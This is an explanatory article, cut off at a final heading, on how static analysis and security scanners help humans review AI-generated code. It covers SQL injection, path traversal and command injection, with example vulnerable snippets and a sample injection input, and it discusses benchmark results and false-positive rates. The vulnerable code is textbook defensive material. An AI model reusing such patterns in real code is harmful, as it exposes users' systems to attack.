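# Static analysis and security scanners as aids to human reviewers of generated code

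## Code review and the tools that support it

In code review, a second person reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. The author, who may have written the change by hand or generated it with a language model, submits it as a proposal, which GitHub and similar hosting services call a pull request. The proposal shows the lines added and removed, usually with a short description of their purpose. A reviewer reads them, asks questions, requests corrections, and then approves or rejects the change. After approval, the author can merge the change into the shared code.

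Security flaws are hard to catch in review because a program that has one usually behaves correctly on ordinary input, so the reviewer has to think of input that nobody intended. Static analysis, which examines code for faults without running it, offers some help, and many reviewers of generated code now have its results alongside the change.

Those results can appear in the editor as underlined text while the author is still working. The reviewer sees only the code the author submits after acting on or ignoring these warnings. Once the author submits the change, a server can run the tools again as automated checks and show a pass or fail mark next to it. Some teams block the merge until every check passes. Many tools also post each warning as a comment on the line it concerns, alongside human reviewers' comments.

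### Linters, scanners and dependency scanners

A linter flags common coding mistakes and departures from style rules. It converts the source text into a syntax tree, which labels each part of the code as a function call, an argument and so on, and then checks the tree against a set of rules. Typical warnings are for unused variables and overly long functions.

A scanner, also called a static application security testing (SAST) tool, looks for security flaws. Some scanners work much like linters but have rules about dangerous calls instead of style, while others trace how values move through the program. Commercial products often combine linting and scanning. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) ran SonarQube, with its default set of about 550 Java rules, on solutions that five language models had written for 4,442 programming problems.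 The tool reported 7,225 issues in the code from one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Of these, 6,661 were "code smells", meaning code that works but is hard to maintain, 423 were bugs and 141 were security vulnerabilities. The proportions were similar for all five models, with vulnerabilities making up around 2% of the total each time. All three researchers work for Sonar, which makes the tool, and they counted warnings rather than confirmed faults. Still, a reviewer who reads the unfiltered output of a combined product will mostly see warnings about maintainability.

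A dependency scanner lists the outside packages that a program uses, with their versions, and checks them against public records of known vulnerabilities. It does not analyze the logic of the new code, so it cannot detect a flaw that the author or the model has just introduced there.

### One SQL injection, two methods

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, text supplied by a user becomes part of the command itself. Here is a small example in Python:

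```python
def show_user():
    user_id = request.args.get("id")
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = " + user_id)
    return cursor.fetchall()
```

The second line takes a value from the requested web address, and the third line appends it to a database command. A visitor who supplies `7` gets user 7's record, but one who supplies `0 OR 1=1` gets every record in the table, because the condition is then true for all of them. The usual fix is to pass the command and the value separately, as in `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = %s", (user_id,))`, so that the database always treats the value as data.

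A pattern rule can catch the faulty version from its third line alone. In Semgrep, a scanner for many languages, such a rule takes one line: `$CURSOR.execute("..." + $X)`. The words with dollar signs stand for any expression and the three dots for any text, so the rule matches every call to `execute` that joins a piece of text to something else. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, has a similar rule for SQL-like strings assembled from parts. Rules like these run in seconds, without analyzing the rest of the program.

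That independence from the rest of the program is also their weakness. If the programmer attaches a table name that is a fixed constant in the code, the Semgrep rule still produces a warning because the call has the same shape. The warning is a false positive, since no visitor can influence the constant. If the programmer instead moves the joining of the text into a helper function in another file and writes `cursor.execute(build_query(user_id))`, the flaw is just as serious, but this rule misses it because the call no longer fits the pattern.

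Data-flow analysis starts from the value's origin. CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer, works this way, and Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, describe how. The tool first converts the source code into a database containing, among other things, a graph of how data moves through the program. Queries then search that database for particular weaknesses. A query for SQL injection needs a list of sources, where outside input enters, and a list of sinks, where such input can do damage. On the example the search goes like this:

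1. `request.args` is on the list of sources, so the value that comes out of it counts as tainted.
2. The assignment copies the value into `user_id`, which is now tainted too.
3. Joining `user_id` to the fixed text produces a longer tainted text.
4. That text reaches the first argument of `execute`, which is on the list of sinks, and CodeQL issues a warning that shows the whole path.

The constant table name triggers no alert because no path leads to it from a source. The helper function only adds a step or two to the value's path. The repaired version passes the value as the second argument of `execute`, and that argument is not a sink.

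The same method can find other flaws if it is given different lists. Morkonda and colleagues asked several models to write a web function that opens an image named in the URL. Google's Gemini produced code that used the name unchecked, and CodeQL flagged it because a visitor could request `../../etc/passwd` and receive a system file. IBM's watsonx produced code that called `send_from_directory`, a library function that only serves files inside a given folder, and CodeQL gave no warning.

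The results depend heavily on the tool's lists, however. If a team's web framework is missing from the list of sources, the tool has no starting point for its search. If the team has written its own function for cleaning input and the tool has no record of it, the tool flags safe code. In the tests by Morkonda and colleagues, CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve kinds of weakness the researchers were looking for. It had no query for three of the six. The six also included SQL injection, for which CodeQL does have a query. The researchers used a language model to look for the remaining weaknesses.

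### Why no analyzer can be exact

Better lists would reduce such errors but could never remove them all. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given property of behavior, unless all programs have that property or none do. One such property is that some input makes the program run a visitor's own SQL command.

The theorem follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every computation, whether it ends. For any computation, one can write a program that carries it out and then runs the faulty database call above. A visitor can attack this program only if the computation ends, because otherwise the program never reaches the database. An analyzer that was right about every such program would therefore determine whether each computation ends, so no such analyzer can exist.

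The designer of a scanner must decide how it handles doubtful cases. A sound tool warns whenever it cannot rule out a flaw, so it misses no flaws of the kind it checks for but raises many false positives. A tool that warns only on strong evidence raises fewer false positives but misses more flaws. Rice's theorem does not fix how many errors a tool makes on the programs people actually write, and a better analysis can reduce both kinds of error. For an analysis of a given quality, however, reducing one kind generally increases the other.

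Commercial pressure has mostly pushed makers of static analysis tools to accept missed bugs in exchange for fewer false positives and faster analysis. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) recount how they turned a research tool into Coverity, a widely sold bug finder. They did not try to prove that code was free of errors. Where a construct caused many false positives or made the analysis too complicated, the tool could skip it, or even skip entire functions or files. Their salespeople ran the tool on a potential customer's code and presented the results almost at once, with no time to weed out bad warnings. After a sale, most customers wanted the nightly run to finish within 12 hours, which for large programs meant analyzing at least 1,400 lines a minute. Around 2000, researchers still argued about whether it was acceptable to miss flaws by design.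 Ten years later, Bessey and colleagues described this as almost the norm for commercial products. Their account is old and comes from a vendor, but vendors make this choice, and the reasons they give still apply.

### Precision, recall and CWE numbers

Two fractions describe where a tool stands on this trade. Precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. Recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports. Imagine a large change with 10 real flaws, and a scanner with two settings:

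| | Warns when in doubt | Warns on strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 20 | 5 |
| Correct warnings | 6 | 4 |
| False positives | 14 | 1 |
| Missed flaws | 4 | 6 |
| Precision | 6 of 20 = 30% | 4 of 5 = 80% |
| Recall | 6 of 10 = 60% | 4 of 10 = 40% |

Neither setting is simply better. The cautious one finds two more flaws and costs the reviewer 13 more false alarms.

A scanner's recall overstates its benefit to a reviewer who would find some of the same flaws without it. If a reviewer working alone would find 5 of the 10 flaws, and the scanner on its cautious setting reports 3 of those 5 along with 3 others, together they could find 8. The scanner reports 6 flaws, but the combined total is only 3 more than the reviewer would find alone. This assumes that the reviewer reads all 20 warnings, judges them correctly and searches the rest of the code as carefully as before.

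A single figure for recall can also mislead, since a tool may be good at finding one kind of flaw and useless at finding another. To distinguish them, researchers and vendors use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of kinds of software weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89, path traversal (the image-file flaw above) is CWE-22, and missing authentication for a critical function is CWE-306. A scanner that reports 9 of 10 cases of CWE-89 and none of 10 cases of CWE-306 has a recall of 45% over the 20, which is far from its recall for either kind. Individual flaws in particular products are recorded in a separate list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which is one of the sources that dependency scanners consult.

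### How often generated code is insecure

Veracode, a company that sells scanners, publishes the longest-running series of measurements. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting (where untrusted text ends up as active content in a web page) and log injection (where it ends up unfiltered in a program's log). In each task, a model must complete a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but gives no guidance on security. Both safe and unsafe code would satisfy the request. Veracode then runs its own scanner on the answer.

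In July 2026, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported an average pass rate of 56%, almost the same as a year earlier. On October 29, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. The announcement gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in the previous autumn's tests, so the best score has improved by one point in a year.

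The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, the blogger Vonk (2026) found that the October category figures do not match the reported average of 62%. Models passed 87.4% of the tests for weak cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection, 18% for cross-site scripting and 12.6% for log injection, which averages 50.4%. Unequal numbers of tasks might explain the gap, but the spring procedure used equal numbers, and its four categories still averaged 49% against a headline of 55%. Vonk also notes that the July edition covered 11 models and the October edition 18, so part of the increase may come from stronger new models.

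The differences between categories are more informative than the average and have changed little from one edition to the next. Veracode's explanation is that models have learned to avoid flaws with a recognizable local pattern, such as a database command with a value pasted into it, but do badly when avoiding a flaw requires following the input through several functions. If that is right, simple pattern rules are most useful against mistakes that current models already tend to avoid.

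An answer passes these tests if Veracode's scanner gives no warning about the flaw in question, but the scanner misses some flaws and warns about some that aren't there. With one possible flaw per answer, the true share of flawed answers equals the share with a warning, multiplied by the scanner's precision and divided by its recall. In October, 38% of answers had a warning. If the scanner had a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, the true share would be 57%. If precision were 60% and recall 90%, it would be 25%. These precision and recall values are invented to show how much the true share can vary at the same pass rate. Veracode also has an interest in the result, since its July release recommends several of its own products as the remedy.

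Another approach is to test whether generated code both works and avoids the flaw that the task invites. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a July 2026 study in which Ilya Kabanov gave 200 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro. The four models produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and were free of the intended flaw. (The sponsor's summary, Checkmarx's *The Weather Report*, gives the same range as a share of the working code. On that reading, the share of all answers would be only slightly lower, between 20% and 34%.) An instruction to follow good security practice raised the result by 1 to 8 percentage points on the tasks set in real projects. Having the model write a threat model first and review its own code afterwards brought it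 to between 47% and 56%, but took four to five times as much computing. In several cases the model's notes named the right defence but its code omitted it, so a sensible plan is poor evidence that the accompanying change is secure.

Checkmarx, which paid for the study, also sells scanners, though Kabanov kept control of the design and conclusions. The study is also not wholly independent of static analysis. One of its two benchmarks, CyberSecEval, judges snippets by static rules in its original 2023 form, while the other, SusVibes, runs tests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built SusVibes from 186 tasks in 100 real projects and found, in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, that 79.3% of the agent solutions that passed the functional tests were insecure.

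The most direct evidence comes from attacking the finished program. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) derived 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and replayed an attack against the programs that coding agents built. Claude Fable 5 did best, producing code that was both functional and secure on 25.1% of the tasks, and five other models managed 16.4% to 24.7%. Some of the researchers belong to the team behind Qwen, one of the models tested, which finished in the middle. The researchers ran the code because reading it can be unreliable. Many of the security tests they took from an earlier collection inspected the source text, and a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comments. They had the tests rewritten, then confirmed that vulnerable code with the fix pasted in as comments would fail.

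The scanner-based figure and the stricter tests both show that flaws are common, but neither gives the rate for generated code in general, because the researchers all chose tasks where flaws were likely. Wu and colleagues even favoured the harder vulnerabilities. Sabra and colleagues, who used general programming problems, got 141 vulnerability warnings from 4,442 Java files written by Claude Sonnet 4, so at most about 3 files in 100 were flagged. On Veracode's Java tasks in July 2026, models failed 70% of the time. The tools and models differ, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but much of the gap must come from the tasks, since code that never touches a database cannot contain an SQL injection flaw. How many flaws a reviewer should expect depends heavily on how much of the change handles input from outside.

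## How often scanner warnings on generated code are wrong

In published counts, the share of scanner warnings that are wrong ranges from 5% to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from which code researchers chose to scan, and some comes from people using "false positive" for three different complaints about warnings.

### Three complaints under one name

In the strict sense, a false positive is a warning about a flaw that the code does not have. Belozerov, Barclay and Sami (2025), in *Secure Coding with AI*, ran four static analysis tools on 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code from ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared online. One of the false positives they describe concerned `memcpy`, a function that copies a given number of bytes, in code that had already checked the size on an earlier line. Such code looks roughly like this:

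```c
int store(const char *input, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
    if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;
    memcpy(buf, input, len);
    return process(buf, len);
}
```

Copying more than 64 bytes into `buf` would overwrite neighbouring memory. The third line prevents this, but a rule that checks only the fourth line still produces a warning.

Reviewers also complain about warnings that are correct but have nothing to do with the change in front of them. In the next example, the author has replaced the line marked with a minus by the line marked with a plus:

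```diff
 def export_report():
     name = request.args.get("name")
-    rows = load_rows(name)
+    rows = load_rows(name, limit=500)
     write_csv("report.csv", rows)
     os.system("zip " + name + ".zip report.csv")
```

The last line passes text from a visitor to the operating system's command shell, so a visitor can run commands on the server. A scanner that reads the whole file warns about this flaw, which should be fixed. But the flaw was there before the change, and a reviewer judging the new limit of 500 rows may well count the warning as noise. Google had this problem in 2006, when it ran the Java bug finder FindBugs over its entire codebase every night. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) reports that telling new warnings from old ones distracted engineers. A later version of the system tried to show only new warnings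 but sometimes misclassified them.

Even when a change introduces a flaw, a scanner's warning may be about something else. Charoenwet and colleagues (2024) found that at least 76% of the warnings in vulnerable C and C++ functions were irrelevant to the vulnerability. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) reports a similar result for Semgrep on nearly 20,000 C and C++ cases. Semgrep flagged 46.5% of the vulnerable cases and 47.9% of the repaired ones, so the vulnerabilities are very unlikely to have triggered most of the warnings.

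The remaining complaint is about a warning that is correct and concerns the new code, but on which nobody acts. Here is a Java example:

```java
checkArgument(count > 0, "count must be positive, got %d", count);
```

`checkArgument`, from Google's Guava library, fills in only the placeholder `%s`, so this message will contain the characters `%d` where the number should be. Sadowski and colleagues describe a check for this kind of mistake, which warned that a call had too many arguments. About once a week, a developer reported the warning as wrong because the numbers of placeholders and arguments seemed to match. The check was right every time, and the reports stopped once the team reworded the warning to state that only `%s` works.

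Google calls a warning an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no positive action after seeing it, whatever the reason. A mistaken warning doesn't count as one if the developer responds by making the code clearer. At Google, a check may appear in code review only if fewer than 10% of its warnings are effective false positives. Studies of generated code have mostly measured whether the flaw is there, not how developers react to the warning.

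### 1,080 programs checked by hand

To measure both false warnings and missed vulnerabilities, someone has to read the code that the scanner didn't flag as well as the code that it did. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) did this for 1,080 Python programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The programs came from an earlier experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025). Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues collected programming tasks that were likely to lead a model into a particular weakness, each labelled with its CWE number. They tested several ways of prompting, including one in which the model writes a program, criticizes its security and then rewrites it. Firouzi and Ghafari used the programs that GPT-4o produced this way for the 108 tasks whose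 target weakness is on the CWE Top 25, a list of the most dangerous weaknesses. There were ten programs per task, or 1,080 in total.

A doctoral student and a master's student labelled the programs under a faculty expert's supervision. One read all 1,080 programs, and the other independently read 108, one for each task. They agreed almost completely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The expert decided the few cases that the students could not settle by discussion.

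The reviewers only looked for the target weakness of each task. A program that they labelled secure might still have had some other flaw, and they did not judge the tools' warnings about other weaknesses. On this basis, 39% of the programs were vulnerable and 61% were secure. (Where the model's criticism of its own code had been specific, 64% of the programs were secure, against 56% where it had been general.)

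Firouzi and Ghafari then compared the labels with the output of CodeQL and Semgrep:

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Semgrep | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Both tools agree | 0.30 | 0.76 |

One in three CodeQL warnings and almost one in two Semgrep warnings were wrong. CodeQL missed about two thirds of the flaws and Semgrep missed a little under half, partly because some kinds of flaw have no pattern for a rule to match.

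### Matching totals, wrong verdicts

Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, close to the experts' 61%, while CodeQL classified 80% as secure. Judged by these totals alone, Semgrep appears accurate and CodeQL far too lenient.

The published rates are enough to reconstruct the individual verdicts, give or take a few programs for rounding. Of the 1,080 programs, 39%, or 421, were vulnerable. With a recall of 0.54, Semgrep flagged 227 of those. With a precision of 0.52, these 227 correct warnings were part of a total of 437, so the other 210 were false positives. The same steps give the figures for CodeQL:

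| | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed program, warning | 143 | 227 |
| Secure program, warning (false positive) | 70 | 210 |
| Flawed program, no warning (missed flaw) | 278 | 194 |
| Secure program, no warning | 589 | 449 |
| Correct verdicts | 732 of 1,080 (68%) | 676 of 1,080 (63%) |

Semgrep missed 194 flawed programs and wrongly flagged 210 secure ones, for a total of 404 wrong verdicts. Because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, the number of programs it flagged (437) is close to the number that were flawed (421). Assigning the 437 warnings at random would have produced the same total and classified about 52% of the programs correctly.

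The percentages in the last row differ from those Firouzi and Ghafari report, which are 65% for Semgrep and 61% for CodeQL. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because the published precision and recall imply at most about 64% for Semgrep and at least 67% for CodeQL, making CodeQL's agreement the higher of the two. The precision and recall are probably more reliable, because they also reproduce the published shares of programs passed as secure, 60% and 80%. Agreement is a poor measure here anyway, because a tool that never gave a warning would be correct for 61% of the programs.

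The cancelling errors matter for research because many studies let a scanner decide which generated programs are secure. Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed nine 2025 papers on secure code generation. Eight used static analysis to evaluate the code, and four of those included no manual inspection. Bruni and colleagues, who relied on scanners themselves, defend this by pointing to an earlier comparison of two models. Scanners found far fewer flaws than people did, but the difference between the models stayed in proportion. This justifies ranking models by scan results as long as the tools make the same errors on each model's code, but it does not help a reviewer judge a particular program.

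According to the agreement row in the published results, both tools gave correct warnings about some 126 programs and false ones about 40, so about 76% of their shared warnings were correct. Subtracting these from Semgrep's totals leaves 271 warnings that Semgrep gave alone, of which only 101, or 37%, were correct. That is roughly the share of flawed programs in the whole collection, so a warning from Semgrep alone was very little evidence of a flaw. Adding CodeQL to Semgrep found only 17 more flaws and produced 30 more false positives. On these programs, the second scanner was mainly useful for deciding which warnings to read first.

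### What a clean result is worth

Of these programs, 39% had their target flaw. A clean CodeQL result lowered the chance of the flaw only to about 32% (278 of the 867 programs without a warning). A clean Semgrep result lowered it to 30%, as did clean results from both tools.

A warning was more informative than the absence of one. It raised the chance that a program was flawed from 39% to 67% with CodeQL and to 52% with Semgrep. A reviewer who relied on CodeQL and skimmed the programs without warnings would have skimmed most of the flawed ones. These figures cover only one named weakness per program, so the chance that a program has no flaws at all is lower than the chance that it is free of that weakness.

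GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the experiment covered only one language and one way of prompting. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a much more favourable result, though from a far smaller sample. Its researchers read 40 generated programs, half with a CodeQL warning and half without. They judged one of the warnings to be false and found flaws in two of the programs without a warning, which gives a precision of 95% and a recall of 90.5%. One of their examples of a false positive is a warning about an overflow that cannot happen. The CodeQL queries had already been inspected manually, after which CodeQL's developers fixed two errors, so the tool had been tuned to the test. The recall also depends on the even split. If only one program in ten drew a warning, the same error rates in each group would give a recall of about 51%.

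Experts do not always agree on what counts as a flaw. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, asked two software engineers, with seven and eight years of experience, to label 50 generated programs as secure or not. The engineers agreed on 33. One considered 30 secure and the other 17. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers had an easier task because they knew which weakness to look for. When reviewers must decide whether a program has any exploitable flaw, a scanner's measured precision depends noticeably on who does the checking.

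*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) offers indirect evidence, from C++, on whether scanners make more mistakes on generated code than on human code. It compared the two using sanitizers, which detect memory errors and similar faults while a program is running. Generated programs triggered them 3.6 times as often as human ones. The static tools did not show this difference. Cppcheck flagged 33% to 46% of the generated programs, depending on the model, and 45% of the human ones, while clang-tidy flagged 27.7% to 33.6% of the generated programs and 59.2% of the human ones. The comparison is loose because many static warnings concern things that sanitizers don't test for, but a reviewer who judged danger by the number of warnings would have misjudged which programs were riskier.

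### The same scanner where flaws are rarer

Bruni and colleagues chose their tasks to provoke flaws, and 39% of the resulting programs had one. Most code that reviewers see will have flaws less often, so a scanner's precision will be lower on it, even if the scanner catches flaws and wrongly flags clean code at the same rates.

Suppose CodeQL runs on 1,000 programs, of which 50 (5%) are vulnerable. With a recall of 0.34, it flags 17 of them. In Firouzi and Ghafari's collection, it wrongly flagged 70 of 659 secure programs (10.6%), and at that rate it also flags about 101 of the 950 secure programs here. Only 17 of the 118 warnings are correct, a precision of about 14%, compared with 67% in the collection.

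In general, if *p* is the share of flawed programs, *r* the recall and *f* the share of secure programs that the tool wrongly flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

As *p* shrinks, there are fewer flaws to find, while the secure programs keep producing false positives. With the rates from the GPT-4o programs, the formula gives:

| Programs with the flaw | CodeQL precision | Semgrep precision | Chance of the flaw after a clean CodeQL result |
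|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 67% | 52% | 32% |
| 12% | 30% | 19% | 9% |
| 5% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| 1% | 3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The last column falls too, but almost entirely because flaws become rarer. At a 5% flaw rate, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw by little more than one percentage point.

It is hard to say which row is closest to everyday work. In *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 GitHub files whose authors credited an AI tool, and reported at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of them. That figure depends on what their tools could detect. Belozerov and colleagues confirmed flaws in 48 of their 2,315 files, or 2%. They looked closely at only 114 files, so the true share is probably higher. However, 25 of the 56 confirmed flaws were in code that users had supplied to ChatGPT.

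The calculation also assumes that secure programs trigger false positives at the same rate everywhere, which is its weakest point. A program without database calls can't set off a rule about them. If a codebase has few flaws because little of its code is risky, false positives will be rarer too, and 14% is too pessimistic. The estimate fits better when a model gets the same risky tasks but makes fewer mistakes, because the code still matches the scanner's pattern rules while more of it is safe. As models improve, reviewers can expect a larger share of the warnings on such code to be wrong, unless scanners improve too.

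One of Lunghi and colleagues' test sets consists of tasks chosen because scanners had flagged a model's solutions to them. On these tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote insecure code less often than two older models, and the warnings about its code had the lowest precision of the three. A language model acting as judge found 47.6% of DeepSeek's flagged programs insecure, compared with 45.5% of all its working programs, so a warning barely raised the likelihood that a program was insecure.

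### Ghost Security's 91%

The base rate also helps explain a figure that critics of scanners often quote. In 2025, Ghost Security, a company that promotes AI-assisted scanning, ran conventional static analysis on nearly 3,000 public GitHub projects in Go, Python and PHP. Help Net Security's *91% noise* reports that only 180 of the 2,116 warnings pointed to real vulnerabilities, a precision of 8.5%.

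The tools in Ghost Security's study need not have been worse than those in Firouzi and Ghafari's, even though the results look far worse. With the error rates it had on the GPT-4o programs, CodeQL would have a precision of 8.5% if about 3% of the programs were flawed. Semgrep would have the same precision if about 5% were flawed. Neither share is implausible for ordinary open-source projects. This calculation only checks whether the two studies' numbers are compatible, because Ghost Security counted warnings in whole projects rather than verdicts on single programs, and the true share of flawed code is unknown.

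Accuracy also varied widely between checks. More than half of the warnings, 1,166, were about command injection in projects that use Flask, a Python web framework, and only six of those were real. A team that disabled that check would have seen 950 warnings, of which 174, or 18%, were correct. For SQL injection in projects using the Go framework Gin, 20% of warnings were correct.

Ghost Security used a strict standard, counting a warning as real only if the program could reach the code in question, a user controlled the input, and nothing else in the program prevented the attack. A language model examined each warning first, and human analysts made the final decision. The company has an interest in finding few real warnings, since it offers AI triage as the remedy. It also did not look at generated code in particular. The 91% figure is therefore little guide to what a reviewer of generated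 code should expect, beyond the general point that warnings are mostly wrong where flaws are rare and rules are broad.

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote new Semgrep and CodeQL rules to find flaws in OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a user's computer. The rules found 66.8% of 217 known vulnerabilities held out for testing with Semgrep, and 75.1% with CodeQL. On the whole current version of OpenClaw, which has 16,433 files, Semgrep produced 3,473 warnings and CodeQL 3,756. The researchers checked 25 warnings from each tool and found that 3 of the 25 (12%) were correct in both cases.

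A sample of fifty warnings is too small for a precise figure, and the rarity of real flaws only partly explains the false warnings. Many of the rules used a variable's name to determine whether an attacker controlled it, so they also flagged trusted settings and command-line arguments. All six correct warnings came from narrow rules that each looked for one specific mistake, while the rules that produced the most warnings had no correct ones in the sample. The high recall did not reflect these problems because it came from a test on known vulnerabilities, where every piece of code had a flaw and false positives were not counted.

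### Why CodeQL warns about safe code

To recognize a false positive, it helps to know what the tool overlooked, which error rates don't show. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 versions of 110 established open-source Java projects, all with known vulnerabilities. They picked the ten queries that gave the most false positives, took 50 false positives from each, and worked out why the code was safe.

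| Why the code was safe | Share of the 500 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The program checks or restricts the value first | 36.6% | Apache Jena deletes a dataset named in a web request, but only if the name is on its list of registered datasets |
| An attacker cannot reach the code in normal use | 29.4% | Apache Tika builds a database command from joined text, in a tool that developers run offline |
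| Only trusted people or systems control the value, or see the output | 27.6% | Apache Kylin uses a name from a web request in a file path, but only administrators can send that request |
| The program releases a lock that CodeQL thinks may stay locked | 5.0% | Apache RocketMQ releases it in a block of code that always runs last |
| The operation at the end of the path is harmless | 1.4% | Apache NiFi writes outside data to an internal stream, not to a web page |

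In most of these cases CodeQL had found just the pattern it was looking for. The missing piece was usually a fact about the program that the query did not take into account. A simplified version of the Kylin code shows how this happens:

```java
@PreAuthorize("hasRole('ADMIN')")
public void replaceKeytab(String principal) {
    File target = new File(CONFIG_DIR, principal + ".keytab");
    copyFile(uploadedFile, target);
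}
```

The value of `principal` comes from a web request and ends up in a file path, as the warning states. Sajadi and colleagues counted the warning as false because the first line restricts the function to administrators. The query for path traversal does not take that line into account. Whether the warning is false depends on how far the project trusts its administrators. In the real code, someone who administers a single project can also call the function. If such a person should not be able to write files elsewhere on the server, the warning is worth re-examining.

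The percentages in the table describe the sample, not the warnings a typical CodeQL user would see. The researchers took equal numbers from each query, but one query, for user input that reaches a log file, had produced 11,613 of the 19,456 false warnings. Among the 50 they examined from this query, the most common reason was that only authorized people could supply the value. Treating trusted input as untrusted therefore probably causes a larger share of false warnings in practice than the 27.6% found in the sample.

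The causes of false positives also vary a lot between queries. For the query about SQL commands built from joined text, half of the false positives were in code that never runs in production, such as tests and examples. For the query about users bypassing a security check, 48 of 50 false positives involved a request that only influenced which part of the program ran next. A reviewer who knows a query's usual mistake can check for that first.

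These programs were not generated, and the mix of causes is likely to differ for those that are. Firouzi and Ghafari examined standalone answers to separate tasks, where questions about who may call a function hardly come up. Checks that the tool fails to recognize are a more likely cause there. But when a model adds code to an existing project, all the causes can occur. In more than half of the 500 false positives, the flagged code was safe because of where it runs or whom the project trusts, and the changed lines often show neither.

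*Can AI find and repair insecure code?*, an account of the ChatGPT study by its researchers, describes manual review of the warnings as the main bottleneck. Running the tools was fairly easy, but review was slow because many snippets were incomplete, and without the surrounding project it was hard to tell a real vulnerability from a false positive.

Sajadi and colleagues also tried to correct the queries. For each cause of false positives, they added conditions under which CodeQL should not report a result, for example when the code is in a test folder or a lock has a matching release. The conditions removed 409 of the 500 false positives the team had studied, but only 15.8% of the results in the full set, because many of them referred to particular functions in particular projects. The conditions also removed 7 of the 56 correct results. Before these changes, CodeQL had detected only 7 of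 the 81 known vulnerabilities its queries could have caught.

Because the conditions have to fit each project, the researchers asked two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to write new ones for 50 further false positives. Each agent succeeded in 14 cases on its own. With the researchers' conditions as templates, Codex succeeded in 28 and Claude Code in 31. Some of the failed conditions ran without error but left the false positive in place, most often for the queries about log files and file paths.

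## Why reviewers ignore warnings

A false positive costs a reviewer the time it takes to check it. Many people who write about static analysis think the damage goes further, because reviewers who keep running into false positives stop taking the tool seriously. This fatigue argument goes as follows:

1. Most of a scanner's warnings are wrong.
2. People who meet many wrong warnings respond less to all warnings, including the correct ones.
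3. Reviewers therefore dismiss real flaws along with the false positives.
4. A tool with fewer false positives would therefore help reviewers catch more real flaws.

In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls that researchers who built static analysis tools generally used to believe that nobody would use one with a high false positive rate.

The first premise did not hold for GPT-4o's answers to risky tasks, but it is often reasonable for everyday code, where flaws are rarer. The rest of the argument is harder to establish because it is about how people respond to warnings.

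### The cry-wolf effect

The idea that false alarms make people ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, comes from research on pilots, air traffic controllers and other machine operators. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) describes how controllers may start to disregard all their alarms if a collision warning often goes off for no reason and sounds the same as the others. Code review tools can create a similar situation by showing a linter's warning about spacing and a scanner's warning about SQL injection in the same kind of comment box.

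In their 1997 review of research on automation, Parasuraman and Riley used "disuse" to mean the neglect or underuse of an automated aid, and named false alarms as a common cause. They attributed many of these alarms to designers who balanced false alarms against misses without considering how rare the dangerous condition was. Scanners have the same problem, because a larger share of their warnings are false when flaws are rarer.

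However, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, people rely on a diagnostic aid less as it gets worse, but may keep relying on it even when its reliability is below about 75% and they would do better without it. CodeQL and Semgrep were both below that level on the GPT-4o programs. A threshold from such different tasks may not apply to code, but the finding is a reason to doubt that reviewers simply ignore a scanner that is often wrong, and some may trust it too much.

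None of this research was about programmers, for whom the effect could be weaker or stronger. It could be weaker because a scanner's warning stays next to the line it concerns, so a reviewer with enough time can read the code and check whether the warning is right, while a pilot may have only seconds to react to an alarm. But a pilot who ignores a true alarm usually learns of the mistake very soon. The effect could be stronger for reviewers because they may never find out that a warning they dismissed was correct, and so have little chance to notice a bad habit.

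### What developers say about false positives

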